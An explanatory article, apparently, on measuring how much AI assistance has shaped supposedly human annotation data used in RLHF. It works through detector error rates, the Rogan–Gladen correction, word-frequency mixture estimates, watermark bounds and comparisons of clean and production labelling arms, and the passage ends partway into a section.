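# Auditing how much supposedly human feedback is shaped by AI

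## What does it mean to say that AI has shaped human feedback?

Human feedback consists of judgments that AI developers collect from people, who are usually paid, to train and test their systems. These people, called annotators, read what a system has produced and respond in one of a few formats. For a pairwise preference, the annotator picks the better of two answers to the same prompt. For a rating, the annotator places a single answer on a scale, such as one for harmfulness. For a written critique, the annotator explains what is wrong with an answer. Much of this work concerns large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

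The dominant way to train on such judgments is reinforcement learning with human feedback (RLHF), which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) breaks into four steps. First, annotators rank possible outputs of the model. Second, where several people ranked the same output, the developer merges their rankings, for instance by majority. Third, the developer uses the merged rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which can then score any output, including ones no annotator has seen. Fourth, the developer tunes the first model towards outputs with high scores. The reward model extrapolates from everything in the labels, including anything that was not meant to be there.

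There is good reason to doubt that the judgments are the annotators' own, as all this assumes. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 100 researchers who had collected free-text answers from crowd workers, and 44 of them had seen LLM-written answers in their data. That counts only the cases researchers noticed, and the less experienced probably missed some, since the figure was 60% among those with more than five years' experience. Estimates from 2023 and 2025 found that about a third of crowd workers or more used AI. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports that contractors on OpenAI projects have lost their jobs for using it.

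An auditor who wants to know how much AI has shaped the feedback in a dataset first has to decide what to count. The dataset being audited is called the production data, meaning feedback that annotators gave in ordinary working conditions.

### How AI gets into a label

In the plainest case, an annotator pastes the task into a chatbot and submits its answer, so the judgment is entirely the AI's. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) uses g(Y₁, Y₂ | X) for the probability that a person prefers response Y₁ to response Y₂ given prompt X, and g̃(Y₁, Y₂ | X) for the probability that an AI does. Bias arises wherever g̃ and g differ. An annotator who copies the AI's answer replaces g with g̃ on that item, and the harm depends on how much the two differ.

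An annotator may also ask for the AI's opinion before deciding, so that the label blends the two judgments. What the annotator asks for seems to matter a good deal. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) gave people who were checking facts different amounts of output from an AI fact-checker. People relied on the AI too much when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence, but not when they saw only search results and quoted evidence. The experiment built the AI's help into the task, but an annotator who asks a chatbot "which answer is better?" probably runs the same risk, and one who asks it to find a source probably runs less of it.

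Sometimes the labelling tool shows annotators AI suggestions they didn't ask for. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had crowd workers tag 200 quotes from community conversations about health and vaccination, using a fixed list of themes and five workers per quote. One group worked unaided. Others saw tags from OpenAI's GPT-4, either as text under the quote or already highlighted on the form. Majority votes among the unaided workers included 40% of the tags GPT-4 proposed, compared with 81–87% among workers who saw the suggestions. Laziness is a poor explanation, since the assisted workers failed the comprehension checks no more often than the others and did not work faster, although they had one extra question to answer, which makes the times harder to compare.

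People also accept wrong suggestions. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, showed 2,784 people emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves and included deliberate errors. Participants caught 82% of the mistyped numbers but only 31% of the errors that required some understanding of the reporting rules to spot. They also made fewer corrections when they had to type in the right value. Because every participant saw suggestions, we can't tell from this experiment how many of these mistakes people would have made on their own.

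The rules sometimes allow such help. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes how its developers built a large preference dataset, and the guideline for their human annotators covers LLM use and web search. AI use in such a dataset is therefore not in itself evidence that annotators broke the rules.

The remaining route is polishing, where the annotator forms a judgment, writes it down and asks an AI to tidy the prose. It applies only to critiques and comments, since a click on "A is better" has no prose to tidy. Polishing can change what a comment means, even though it is meant to change only the wording. The other routes (copying, asking first and seeing a suggestion) can change the judgment itself. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three LLMs revise 86 student essays from 2021 using an expert's comments. Even when told to fix only the grammar,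 the models shifted the meaning. One student had written that "perhaps" America was not ready for self-driving cars, and the grammar edit dropped the "perhaps" and added a condition under which the country would be ready.

In a trial by the same researchers, 100 people wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and some of them could use an LLM. Heavy users were 68.9% more likely than the control group to end up neutral on the question. People who only consulted the LLM for information or advice wrote essays much like the control group's. This suggests that light use has little effect, but participants chose how much to use the LLM, and the heavy users may have cared less about the question to begin with.

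When an AI comments on a draft and the person rewrites it, the AI's influence falls between changing the wording and changing the judgment. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, tested this on peer reviews at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. Of the reviewers who received AI comments, 26.6% revised their text, compared with 9.4% of the control group. The researchers designed the tool to sharpen points already in the review and to add no new ones. But they also designed it to tell reviewers when the paper already answered their question, and a reviewer who takes that advice changes part of the assessment.

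### The AI-use share and the changed-label share

People who discuss this problem often confuse two quantities. The AI-use share is the fraction of labels for which the annotator consulted or copied an AI. The changed-label share is the fraction of labels that would have been different if the annotator had worked without AI.

Take 1,000 pairwise preferences, of which annotators made 300 with AI. Suppose that on 240 of those 300 the AI's answer matched what the annotator would have said anyway. Then AI changed 60 labels:

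AI-use share = 300 / 1,000 = 30%

changed-label share = 30% × (1 − 240/300) = 30% × 20% = 6%

The same 30% is compatible with AI having changed anywhere from none of the labels, if it always matches the annotator, to 30% of them, if it never does. The share of labels that involved AI also differed from the share that AI changed in the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues. Everyone in the assisted groups saw the AI's tags, but a human majority would have applied 40% of those tags unprompted.

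The AI-use share also depends on whether one counts labels or annotators. If 50 annotators produced 20 of the 1,000 labels each, the 300 labels made with AI could come from 15 people who used it every time (30% of annotators) or from all 50 using it on six labels each (100%). Published estimates such as "a third of crowd workers" are shares of people, and converting them to shares of labels requires knowing how often each person used AI. From here on, the AI-use share means the share of labels unless annotators are specified.

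Using an AI's general rate of agreement with people to get from one share to the other would probably understate the damage, because annotators don't use AI at random. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang, Izzo and colleagues, 2024) found more AI text in peer reviews whose writers reported low confidence. If annotators also use AI on the items they find hard, the example works only if the 80% agreement holds on those items, where it may well be lower than elsewhere.

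The phrase "would have been different" raises a deeper difficulty, because people also change their answers without AI. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of responses again after three days and preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The sample is small, but at that rate an auditor who asked annotators to redo the 1,000 labels would find about 320 differences, compared with the 60 that AI caused. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that annotators often have no settled preference to report and construct one on the spot from cues in the context. If so, an AI's opinion is one more cue, and for some items there was never a fixed human answer for it to displace. An auditor therefore has to estimate the changed-label share by comparing groups of labels, since a single label doesn't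 show whether AI changed it.

Why worry about 6% when a third of labels wobble anyway? Mainly because of direction. Wobbles that go both ways tend to cancel when a reward model trains on thousands of labels, and changes that all go one way do not. In the essay experiments of Abdulhai and colleagues, human revisions scattered in many directions while all three LLMs moved the essays the same way. In the tagging experiment, the theme "basing decisions on data" went from 4 quotes to 19 once workers saw GPT-4's suggestions, which is enough to change what an analyst would conclude about the community. (Human inconsistency is not pure noise either: Ghafouri and colleagues found that it leaned in particular directions in two RLHF datasets.)

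A label changed by AI may be better than the original. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, the AI alone judged 87.7% of sentences correctly and the average human rater 75.1%, so a rater who secretly copied the AI would have looked unusually accurate. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%, so copying every answer would have discarded human judgment where it was more accurate than the AI's.

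How much the AI-use share matters, apart from any labels that AI changed, depends on the annotators' role. Coyne distinguishes three roles. Annotators may apply the designers' standards to cases the designers have no time to judge, provide independent evidence about some fact, or represent the public with some authority to settle how a system should behave. In the first role, the developer loses little if the AI's answer matches the one the annotator would have given. In the second, the developer loses the independence of the evidence, because many annotators who consult one chatbot are closer to a single witness. In the third, a copied label has a poor claim to count at all, even when it matches, because the person whose view was supposed to count did not give one.

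### Judging a dataset and judging a person

Every test for AI use makes mistakes, whatever it looks at. Two numbers describe them. The catch rate is the probability that the test flags a label made with AI, and the false alarm rate is the probability that it flags a label made without. Here is how a test with a catch rate of 70% and a false alarm rate of 10%, both invented for illustration, would sort the 1,000 labels on average:

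| | Made with AI (300) | Made without AI (700) |
|---|---|---|
| Test flags the label | 210 (catch rate 70%) | 70 (false alarm rate 10%) |
| Test does not flag it | 90 | 630 |

A flag from this test is poor grounds for accusing anyone. Of the 280 flagged labels, 70, or one in four, were made without AI. The proportion of wrong flags rises when AI use is rarer. If only 5% of labels were made with AI, the same test would flag 35 labels made with AI and 95 made without, so nearly three in four flags would be wrong. Multiple flags against the same annotator are weaker evidence than they might seem, because the errors can share a cause. For example, a style-based test will repeatedly flag someone whose natural prose is stiff and formal.

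Researchers still punish people on such grounds. Of the 44 in the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues who had seen LLM answers, 17 rejected submissions and 17 blocked workers. They most often relied on an AI-like style and unusually fast work as signs, but a person who works fast and writes blandly may not have used an LLM.

The same test works fairly well for estimating the share of labels in the whole dataset that involved AI. It would flag about 100 of the 1,000 labels if none had involved AI and about 700 if all had. A count of 280 is 30% of the way from 100 to 700, so the auditor correctly estimates that 30% of the labels involved AI, without knowing which flags are false. If the errors are independent, chance would typically move the count by about 11 flags and the estimate by about two percentage points, and the estimate becomes more precise as the number of labels grows.

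Liang and colleagues demonstrated this advantage in 2024. They estimated the AI share of a whole collection of peer reviews from the frequency of certain adjectives, without classifying any single review. On test collections where they knew the true share, their estimate was off by less than 2.4 percentage points, while the best method that judged texts one at a time was off by as much as 11.2 points. They estimated that 10.6% of sentences in ICLR's 2024 reviews were substantially AI-modified. The same method gave 1.6% for the previous year's reviews, written before ChatGPT existed, so its false-positive rate was small compared with the 10.6% estimate.

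Averaging reduces random error, and correction accounts for error rates that the auditor knows. Neither helps if the auditor has the rates wrong, for example because the annotators in the production data write differently from the people whose writing was used to calibrate the test. Liang and colleagues warn that a large shift in the proportion of non-native speakers could make their estimates inaccurate. Their method also responds much the same to a review that an AI wrote from scratch as to one that an AI expanded from a reviewer's own notes, although in the second case the judgment was the reviewer's. Catch rates and false alarm rates describe only how well a test detects AI use, so even a test with no errors would report 30% for the 1,000 labels above, and the auditor would still have to find the 6% some other way.

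## How are imperfect signs of AI use turned into a share of the dataset?

When a detector flags 12% of the written comments in a dataset, the share made with AI is rarely 12%, because the detector flags some comments made without AI and misses some made with it. An auditor who knows the detector's error rates can correct for both mistakes with a short formula, but most of the difficulty is in finding those rates.

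### Correcting the flagged fraction

Write s for the AI-use share, c for the catch rate and f for the false alarm rate. Comments made with AI are a fraction s of the dataset, and the detector flags a fraction c of them. The remaining comments are a fraction 1 − s, and the detector flags a fraction f of those. Adding the two gives

flagged fraction = s × c + (1 − s) × f = f + s × (c − f)

and solving for s gives

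s = (flagged fraction − f) / (c − f)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen correction, after Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, who published it in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a condition is from an imperfect screening test. It is the calculation that turned 280 flags into a share of 30% in the example of 1,000 labels. Here is what it gives for 12% flagged and a catch rate of 80%:

| False alarm rate | Calculation | AI-use share |
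|---|---|---|
| 2% | (12 − 2) / (80 − 2) | 12.8% |
| 5% | (12 − 5) / (80 − 5) | 9.3% |
| 10% | (12 − 10) / (80 − 10) | 2.9% |

A false alarm rate of 12% would bring the estimate down to zero, and anything higher would make it negative. A clearly negative estimate usually means the auditor has the false alarm rate wrong.

In this example, errors in the catch rate affect the estimate less than errors in the false alarm rate. With a false alarm rate of 5%, lowering the assumed catch rate from 80% to 60% raises the estimate from 9.3% to 12.7%. Near the 9.3% estimate, a one-percentage-point error in the false alarm rate moves the estimate by about 1.2 points, while the same error in the catch rate moves it by about 0.12. When AI use is rare, nearly all comments are written without AI, so many could be falsely flagged and few could be missed. The catch rate matters more as AI use grows, and the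 two rates matter equally when the AI-use share is 50%.

The first number to check is the divisor, c − f, which is how much more often the detector flags comments made with AI than other comments. If c − f is close to zero, the flagged fraction hardly changes with the AI-use share, and dividing by c − f greatly magnifies small errors in the other numbers.

### Uncertainty in the error rates

Auditors estimate the two error rates by running the detector on comments whose origin they know. Suppose an auditor has 200 comments that people wrote unaided, of which the detector flags 5%, and 200 that an AI wrote, of which it flags 80%. Samples of 200 leave a good deal of doubt about both rates, and the interval around the AI-use share has to include that doubt. An approximate formula is

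variance of s ≈ [V(flagged fraction) + (1 − s)² × V(f) + s² × V(c)] / (c − f)²

where V is the variance of a measured proportion, p(1 − p)/n for a proportion p measured on n comments. The table shows the 95% intervals this gives around the estimate of 9.3%:

| Comments in the dataset | Treating both error rates as exact | Including their uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.6% to 12.0% | 4.7% to 13.9% |
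| 100,000 | 9.1% to 9.6% | 5.6% to 13.1% |

(Both columns treat comments as independent. Comments by the same annotator usually aren't, which widens the intervals further.)

A hundred times more data makes the middle column look extremely precise but barely helps the column that includes uncertainty from the 200 human comments, because a larger dataset shrinks only the first term in the formula. At 100,000 comments, nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from those 200, so the auditor would do better to collect more human comments. The middle column can also be badly wrong. If the true false alarm rate were 7%, which a sample of 200 could easily show as 5%, the AI-use share would be 6.8%.

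### Where the error rates come from

The formula accounts for chance variation in the calibration samples, but not for error from calibrating on the wrong kind of text, which seems to be the bigger problem in practice.

A detector's false alarm rate can be much higher on the data being audited than on a test collection. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) scored 5.1 million pages collected by the public archive Common Crawl between 2019 and August 2026. They set their main detector, an openly available version of Pangram, to flag 1% of the human texts in a standard test collection. On pages from before 2022, when so little AI text was online that they could treat every flag as a false alarm, it flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. An auditor who relied on the 1% figure and the detector's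 72% catch rate on one benchmark would have concluded that almost four in ten of the bilingual pages contained AI text.

To check whether the flagged pages contained early AI text, the researchers ran 20,100 of the old pages through Pangram 4, a newer commercial detector. It flagged two, neither of which was among the 1,593 that the open version had flagged. The open version's false alarms also clustered within websites, as they would if it were reacting to page templates.

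Pages from before 2022 are a good source for the false alarm rate because they are the same kind of text as the pages under study. An auditor of human feedback can use comments from before ChatGPT, or a clean arm, meaning a group of annotators who work on the same items in conditions meant to exclude AI. Old text can differ from new text for reasons other than AI, and this is a bigger problem for comments than for web pages because the vendor may have replaced most of the annotators and rewritten the guidelines in the meantime.

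The catch rate is harder to estimate because nobody has a collection of ordinary web pages known to be AI-written. Visokay and colleagues instead relied on benchmarks, on which the main detector caught between 66% and 100% of English texts involving AI. They had to leave out one benchmark because its texts resembled the detector's training data. Including it would have raised the average catch rate for fully AI-written English from 72.5% to 89.9% and made the estimated share about 20% too low.

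Their statistical model extends the Rogan–Gladen idea. It estimates the AI share and both error rates together, lets the false alarm rate vary by language, length and type of site, and carries the uncertainty through to the final interval. It estimates that about 24% of pages in August 2026 had AI-written or AI-edited text, with an interval of 22.9% to 24.4%. That interval is surprisingly narrow given how much the catch rate varied between benchmarks. The researchers acknowledge that, after 2021, a change in the catch rate looks just like a change in the share, and only their prior assumption about how far the catch rate could move separates the two. The width of the interval depends partly on that assumption.

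The second detector, Binoculars, caught 72.7% of the AI texts in one large benchmark, but that performance did not carry over to the web pages. There, the fitted model's estimates of the difference between its catch rate and its false alarm rate ranged from −0.06 to 0.04, depending on the type of page. Calculating the AI share requires dividing by this difference, so an auditor who had only Binoculars would have been dividing by roughly zero and could not have produced a reliable estimate.

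Visokay and colleagues summarise simpler corrections used in studies of academic writing. Yanai Elazar and Maria Antoniak (2026) applied Rogan–Gladen to Pangram's verdicts on research papers, comparing review articles with other papers. Giuseppe Russo and colleagues (2025), who studied peer reviews at ICLR, subtracted a false alarm rate from the flagged fraction but didn't divide by c − f. This gives a lower bound, because c − f can't be more than 1. In the example, the bound is 12% − 5% = 7%. It is useful to an auditor who distrusts every available catch rate, though it still depends on the false alarm rate.

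With annotators, the false alarm rate may depend most on who is writing. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*, a Stanford dissertation (Liang, 2026), reports a test of seven detectors on essays by non-native speakers taking the TOEFL English exam. The detectors misclassified more than half of these essays as AI-generated but made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. An auditor who calibrated on the American essays and then audited a largely non-native workforce would find a large share of AI use even if no one had used AI.

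In the same experiments, the detectors flagged the TOEFL essays much less often after ChatGPT improved their word choice. This is a worse problem for the correction, because polishing with AI can push the catch rate for writers like these below the false alarm rate. More AI use then produces fewer flags, and an auditor who assumes the catch rate is higher gets a lower estimate of AI use.

Those detectors date from the GPT-3.5 era, and newer ones are much better. Two flags on 20,100 old pages is a false alarm rate of about 0.01%, so subtracting false alarms barely changes the estimate for text of that kind. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about how much AI text the detector catches. Pangram 4 caught only 70.8% of the AI texts in a non-English benchmark.

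### What short comments do to a detector

Web pages are longer than much of what annotators write. Visokay and colleagues excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of text, about 80 English words, because current detectors are unreliable on very short passages. This cutoff excludes single comments and reviews, and it would probably exclude many annotators' critiques.

Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, measured how detectors fail on short text. They used passages of 10 to 200 tokens, the word fragments that language models process, so the shortest were only a handful of words. The human passages came from Wikipedia, news and product reviews, and two open models wrote the AI ones. The detectors they studied work by averaging a score over the tokens in a passage. An average over few tokens varies more, so more human passages cross a fixed threshold by chance. If human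 text has the same average score at every length, a threshold set at length n₀ gives, at length n, a false alarm rate of

f(n) = 1 − Φ(z × √(n/n₀))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is the normal value for the intended rate (2.33 for 1%). A 1% false alarm rate then becomes 5% at half the length and 12.2% at a quarter.

Binoculars behaved roughly this way. With a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms at 200 tokens, it flagged 29.4% of human passages at 10 tokens. A simpler detector based on log-likelihood, which measures how predictable the text is to a language model, flagged only 1.0%, because its average score for human text falls as passages get shorter, and that outweighed the extra variation. An auditor who applies a long-text threshold to short comments therefore can't assume the error goes in a particular direction.

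In the experiments, setting a separate threshold for each text length brought the average false alarm rate back to 5% at every length, but catch rates remained poor. The three detectors caught between 3% and 11% of AI passages at 10 tokens, and between 36% and 59% at 200 tokens.

When passages are very short, a small error in the false alarm rate can greatly change the corrected estimate. At 10 tokens, Binoculars had a measured catch rate of 10.5% and a false alarm rate of 5.9%, a difference of 4.6 points. If the true AI-use share were around 10%, a one-point error in the false alarm rate would move the estimate by about 20 points, compared with less than 2 points at 200 tokens. The log-likelihood detector gives no usable estimate at 10 tokens because it flagged a slightly higher share of human passages than AI ones.

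Matching the length of the text is not enough, because the false-alarm rate also varies by source. In Janga and Zhan's tests at 50 tokens, a log-likelihood threshold that gave about 5% false alarms over three sources combined gave 13.2% on Wikipedia and 0.8% on news. They did not test detectors trained on labelled examples, which may do better on short text, but even the open version of Pangram needs at least 50 words.

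An auditor could join all of an annotator's comments into one text and have the detector classify it once. The result would be closer to the share of annotators who used AI than to the share of comments written with it. If someone used AI for a third of their comments, the detector might classify the combined text either way.

### Estimating the share from word frequencies

In 2024, Liang and colleagues analyzed peer reviews with a method that treats the dataset as a mixture of human and AI writing and estimates which proportions best explain the words in it. The method doesn't classify individual texts, and it works on sentences, so short comments are less of an obstacle.

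Take one word. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "meticulous" appears in 1 of every 1,000 sentences people write and in 21 of every 1,000 an AI writes. If it appears in 3 of every 1,000 sentences in the dataset, then

AI share of sentences = (3 − 1) / (21 − 1) = 10%

This is the Rogan–Gladen calculation again, with the word as a very weak detector. Its false alarm rate is 0.1% and its catch rate is 2.1%, but a dataset can contain enough sentences to make the difference detectable. Some real shifts are larger than the one in this example. Liang reports that the probability of "meticulous" appearing in a sentence of an ICLR review rose 34.7-fold in 2024, and that of "commendable" 9.8-fold.

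The full method combines many words. For each sentence x, let P(x) be the probability of its particular combination of tracked words in human writing, and Q(x) the probability in AI writing. The estimate is the value of a that maximises

sum over all sentences of log[(1 − a) × P(x) + a × Q(x)]

A sentence that is equally likely under P and Q has no effect on the result. Three detectors that classify texts one at a time (RADAR, Deepfake and DetectGPT) returned almost the same AI share on the researchers' test collections, whatever the true share was. This happens when a detector's catch rate and false alarm rate are nearly equal.

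To use the method on feedback, an auditor needs a large body of comments to audit, a sample of human comments on the same kind of task to estimate P, and a sample of AI comments to estimate Q. The AI sample is easy to produce, since the auditor can give the annotators' tasks to a chatbot. Results were stable when the researchers changed the prompt that generated their AI reviews. They depended more on which words the method used, and adjectives worked better than adverbs, verbs or nouns. An auditor working now would have to generate fresh AI comments, because there is little reason to expect current models to favour the same adjectives as 2023 models.

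The human sample is the weak point, as it was for detectors. If annotators have picked up chatbot vocabulary from reading chatbot answers, a sample from before ChatGPT would understate how often they use words like "meticulous" unaided, and the method would count the difference as AI use. The method also estimates a share of sentences, and converting that to a share of comments requires knowing whether AI wrote whole comments or scattered sentences.

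None of this works for a bare choice between answer A and answer B, which contains no words to count. Replacing the rate of using a word with the rate of choosing A in the same equation fails when developers shuffle the order of the two answers, as they commonly do. People and AI systems without a position bias then both choose A half the time, so the difference between their rates, which the equation divides by, is zero.

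Choosing a different feature helps only to a limited extent, because the estimate still depends heavily on how often unaided annotators' choices show that feature. Suppose AI systems pick the longer answer 70% of the time, and the longer answer is picked 63% of the time in the production data. If unaided annotators would pick it 60% of the time, the AI-use share is (63 − 60) / (70 − 60) = 30%. If they would pick it 62% of the time, the share is 12.5%. The auditor would need to know the unaided rate on these same items to within about one percentage point, and can't get it from the production data.

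### When the catch rate is unknown

Every method so far depends on knowing what AI-made text looks like when it reaches the dataset. But annotators can edit the text they copy, and nobody records how much they change, so an auditor may have to draw conclusions without a reliable catch rate.

In the earlier example, 12% of the dataset is flagged and the false alarm rate is 5%. The catch rate can't exceed 100%, so the AI-use share is at least (12 − 5) / (100 − 5) = 7.4%. If the auditor is sure that the catch rate is at least 80%, the share is at most 9.3%. If the auditor is sure only that the catch rate is at least 40%, the share could be as high as 20%, and with a minimum of 12% it could be as high as 100%. Statisticians call this partial identification. However large the sample, the data only narrow the share to a range, and the width of that range depends on what the auditor is willing to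 assume.

Ye (2026), in *Prevalence Bounds for Edited Watermarked Text*, works this out for watermarks, statistical patterns that an AI provider builds into its model's output. In one common scheme, a secret key marks a random half of the vocabulary as "green" before each token, and the model favors green tokens. About half the tokens in text written without the model are green, so a text with far more of them probably came from the model. Since the key is independent of what people write, the number of green tokens in human text depends only on chance, and the key holder can in theory calculate the false alarm rate exactly.

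Editing still leaves the catch rate unknown, because a watermarked document that someone has rewritten heavily enough looks exactly like a human one. The dataset can't rule out that every unflagged document is one of these, so without limits on editing, the upper end of the range is 100%.

To lower the upper end, Ye makes three assumptions: a minimum share of tokens that keep their watermark signal, a maximum share that editors replace in place with other tokens, and a limit on how predictable the model's next token can be. The third is needed because a model with only one plausible next token produces it regardless of the watermark key, so nearly deterministic text such as code or lists carries little watermark. Together the assumptions imply a minimum catch rate, which Ye uses in the Rogan–Gladen formula to calculate the upper end. Auditors can't check the assumptions from the audited dataset,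 so Ye recommends reporting the upper end under a range of them.

In the main experiment, Ye assembled datasets of 2,000 documents, 20% of which were generated by one of two small open models and then randomly edited. Assuming that at least 30% of the watermark signal survived, the method estimated the AI share at about 14% to 38%. This range rules out a mostly AI-generated dataset but doesn't distinguish a 20% share from a 35% share. Part of its width is due to chance and would shrink with more documents. In simulations with 20,000 documents and the same 20% share, the lower end stayed near 19%, while the upper end depended on document length and the assumptions. The upper end was below 30% in 25 of the 36 combinations tested and reached 78% in the weakest.

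The exact false alarm rate turns out to be less of a comfort than it sounds. Ye simulated human documents that set off up to one percentage point fewer false alarms than the theory predicts, and counted how often the 95% interval still contained the true share:

| Documents | Allowance for chance | Interval correct, true share 5% | Interval correct, true share 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 3.9 points | 99.5% | 100% |
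| 20,000 | 1.2 points | 71.5% | 94% |
| 100,000 | 0.6 points | 0% | 26% |

With 2,000 documents, the interval is wide enough to include the true value despite the error. As the dataset grows, the allowance for chance shrinks but the error stays at one point, so with 100,000 documents the interval narrows around the wrong value. An error of this size is hard to detect in advance. Among 12,000 real human documents, the largest deviation from theory was 1.1 points, and Ye could not firmly distinguish it from chance.

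The remedy is to measure the false alarm rate on a separate reference sample of human documents and include the uncertainty of that measurement in the interval, as with ordinary detectors. The resulting intervals contained the true share in every simulated setting, but they were wider. For 100,000 documents, a true share of 5% and no error in the theory, the average interval was 3.4% to 6.1% when Ye relied on the theoretical rate, 2.2% to 7.4% with 40,000 reference documents, and 0.4% to 9.5% with 4,000. The reference documents must also be of the same kind as the human documents in the dataset.

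Watermarks can detect only some of the AI use in feedback data. Only the holder of the secret key, or an auditor it gives access to, can run the calculation, which counts comments copied from any other company's model as human. Ye leaves out documents with fewer than 50 usable tokens, and the guarantees don't cover text that a second AI has paraphrased. The method would best suit an AI developer that watermarks its own chatbot's output and whose contractors copy from that chatbot.

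## What does comparing labels made with and without AI show?

An auditor can collect labels that people made without AI on the same items and compare them with the production data. This works for comments and also for ratings, rankings and choices, which contain no text for a detector to analyse. It also comes closer than a detector to measuring the share of labels that AI changed, because it compares the labels themselves rather than signs of how people made them.

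### The three-arm design

The auditor draws a random sample of items from the ordinary queue and has three groups, or arms, label them. In the production arm, annotators label the items as part of their normal work, without knowing the items belong to an audit. In the clean arm, annotators work in conditions meant to exclude AI. In the AI arm, either a chatbot produces the labels or annotators have to consult one. Assigning annotators to the arms at random should make the groups similar in skill and taste.

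If labelling every item three times costs too much, the auditor can divide the items among the arms at random. A chatbot can still label all of them cheaply, so the auditor can check how often each arm's labels match the chatbot's.

*A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024) describes something close to this design. Assessors at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology judged how relevant passages of text were to search topics. They worked unaided in one condition, saw only the passages left after an LLM had filtered the pool in another, and edited the LLM's judgments in a third. A fourth condition used only the LLM's judgments and could cover every topic because it needed no human labour. The researchers knew which judgments involved the LLM, which an auditor would have to work out for the production data.

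### Comparing label frequencies

The simplest comparison is how often each label occurs with and without AI. Matching frequencies are weak evidence that AI had no influence. Suppose annotators mark 1,000 answers as harmful or harmless. Without AI, they would call 300 harmful. An AI would also call 300 harmful, but only 200 answers would be on both lists. If the annotators copied every AI label, the share labeled harmful would stay at 30%, but 200 labels would change, 100 in each direction.

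Frequencies that differ are more useful, because they put a minimum on the AI-use share. For each category k, let c be its share of clean labels, a its share of AI-made labels and p its share of production labels. If production is a mixture of clean and AI-made labels, with AI-use share s, then

p = (1 − s) × c + s × a

p − c = s × (a − c)

The total variation distance between two sets of labels is half the sum of these differences over all categories, ignoring their signs. It runs from 0 when the frequencies are identical to 1 when the two sets have no category in common. Adding up the second equation in this way gives

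distance(production, clean) = s × distance(AI, clean)

The distance on the right can't be more than 1, so s is at least the distance between production and clean labels. Here is an invented example with three ratings:

| Rating | Clean arm | AI arm | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 50% | 30% | 46% |
| Somewhat harmful | 30% | 60% | 36% |
| Very harmful | 20% | 10% | 18% |

The distance between production and clean labels is (4 + 6 + 2) / 2 = 6%, so AI was involved in at least 6% of production labels. The distance between the AI arm's labels and the clean labels is (20 + 30 + 10) / 2 = 30%, so if the auditor also trusts the AI arm, the AI-use share is 6 / 30 = 20%.

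The 6% rests on fewer assumptions than the 20%. Turning 100 labels split 50, 30 and 20 into labels split 46, 36 and 18 requires changing at least six of them. So 6% is a minimum for the changed-label share, and also for the AI-use share, since AI can change only the labels it was involved in. This remains true even if annotators use AI only for the hard items, which would make the mixture equation, and therefore the 20%, invalid. The minimum does require a clean arm that labels the way the production annotators would have without AI, and enough labels, because chance differences tend to increase the measured distance.

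The minimum can be far below the true share. *The Influence of Fraudulent AI-Generated Responses on Software Engineering Surveys* (2026) removed nine suspicious responses from a survey of 128 professionals about LLMs. The answer that changed most was thinking about LLMs "often", which fell from 42.2% to 38.7%. These percentages imply that eight of the nine removed respondents had chosen "often". If the remaining 119 responses were all genuine, the true share is 7.0%, but the minimum, which is the distance between the full survey and the genuine responses, is only 3.5%. The minimum is low even though the suspicious respondents mostly gave the same answer, because many of the other respondents also chose "often".

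An auditor can detect some of the shifts that cancel out overall by calculating the distance within groups of items and averaging the results. Suppose people label 30% of medical answers and 30% of political answers harmful, while the AI labels 40% and 20% harmful, respectively. With an AI-use share of 30% and equal numbers of each type of answer, 30% of all answers would still be labeled harmful in production. But the figure would be 33% for medical answers and 27% for political ones, so the average distance would be 3 percentage points. Using smaller groups reveals more of these opposing shifts but also adds more chance variation.

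### Comparing agreement with the AI

The finest comparison is item by item. The auditor has an AI label each item once, as a reference, and measures how often the labels in each arm match it. Suppose they match on 60% of items in the clean arm, 95% in the AI arm and 67% in production. (The AI arm falls short of 100% because chatbots don't always repeat their answers.) Then

AI-use share = (67 − 60) / (95 − 60) = 7 / 35 = 20%

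This is the Rogan–Gladen correction again, with "matches the AI" as the flag and a false alarm rate of 60%. Shuffling the order of the two answers doesn't interfere with the correction, because the AI prefers the same answer to a given prompt wherever it appears on the screen.

Agreement with the reference rose by seven points, so AI changed at least 7% of the labels. Ordinary human inconsistency doesn't affect this minimum, since it is present in the clean arm too. Among the 20% of labels made with AI, 40% would have disagreed with the reference if the annotators had worked unaided, and 5% disagree with it now. If each choice had only two options, at most 45% of these labels changed, which is 9% of the dataset. An auditor who cares mainly about changed labels can skip the AI arm and still get the 7% minimum.

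The auditor has to make this calculation on individual labels, before anyone merges them. Suppose five annotators judge each item, and each matches the AI independently at the rates above. Their majority vote would match the AI on 68.3% of items in the clean arm, 99.9% in the AI arm and 79.5% in production. The same formula would then give an AI-use share of over 35%, because voting amplifies a small tendency, shared by the annotators, to agree with the AI.

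### When annotators follow only some of the advice

The 20% estimate assumes that, for every label made with AI, the annotator followed the AI as closely as people in the AI arm did, but experiments suggest that annotators often don't.

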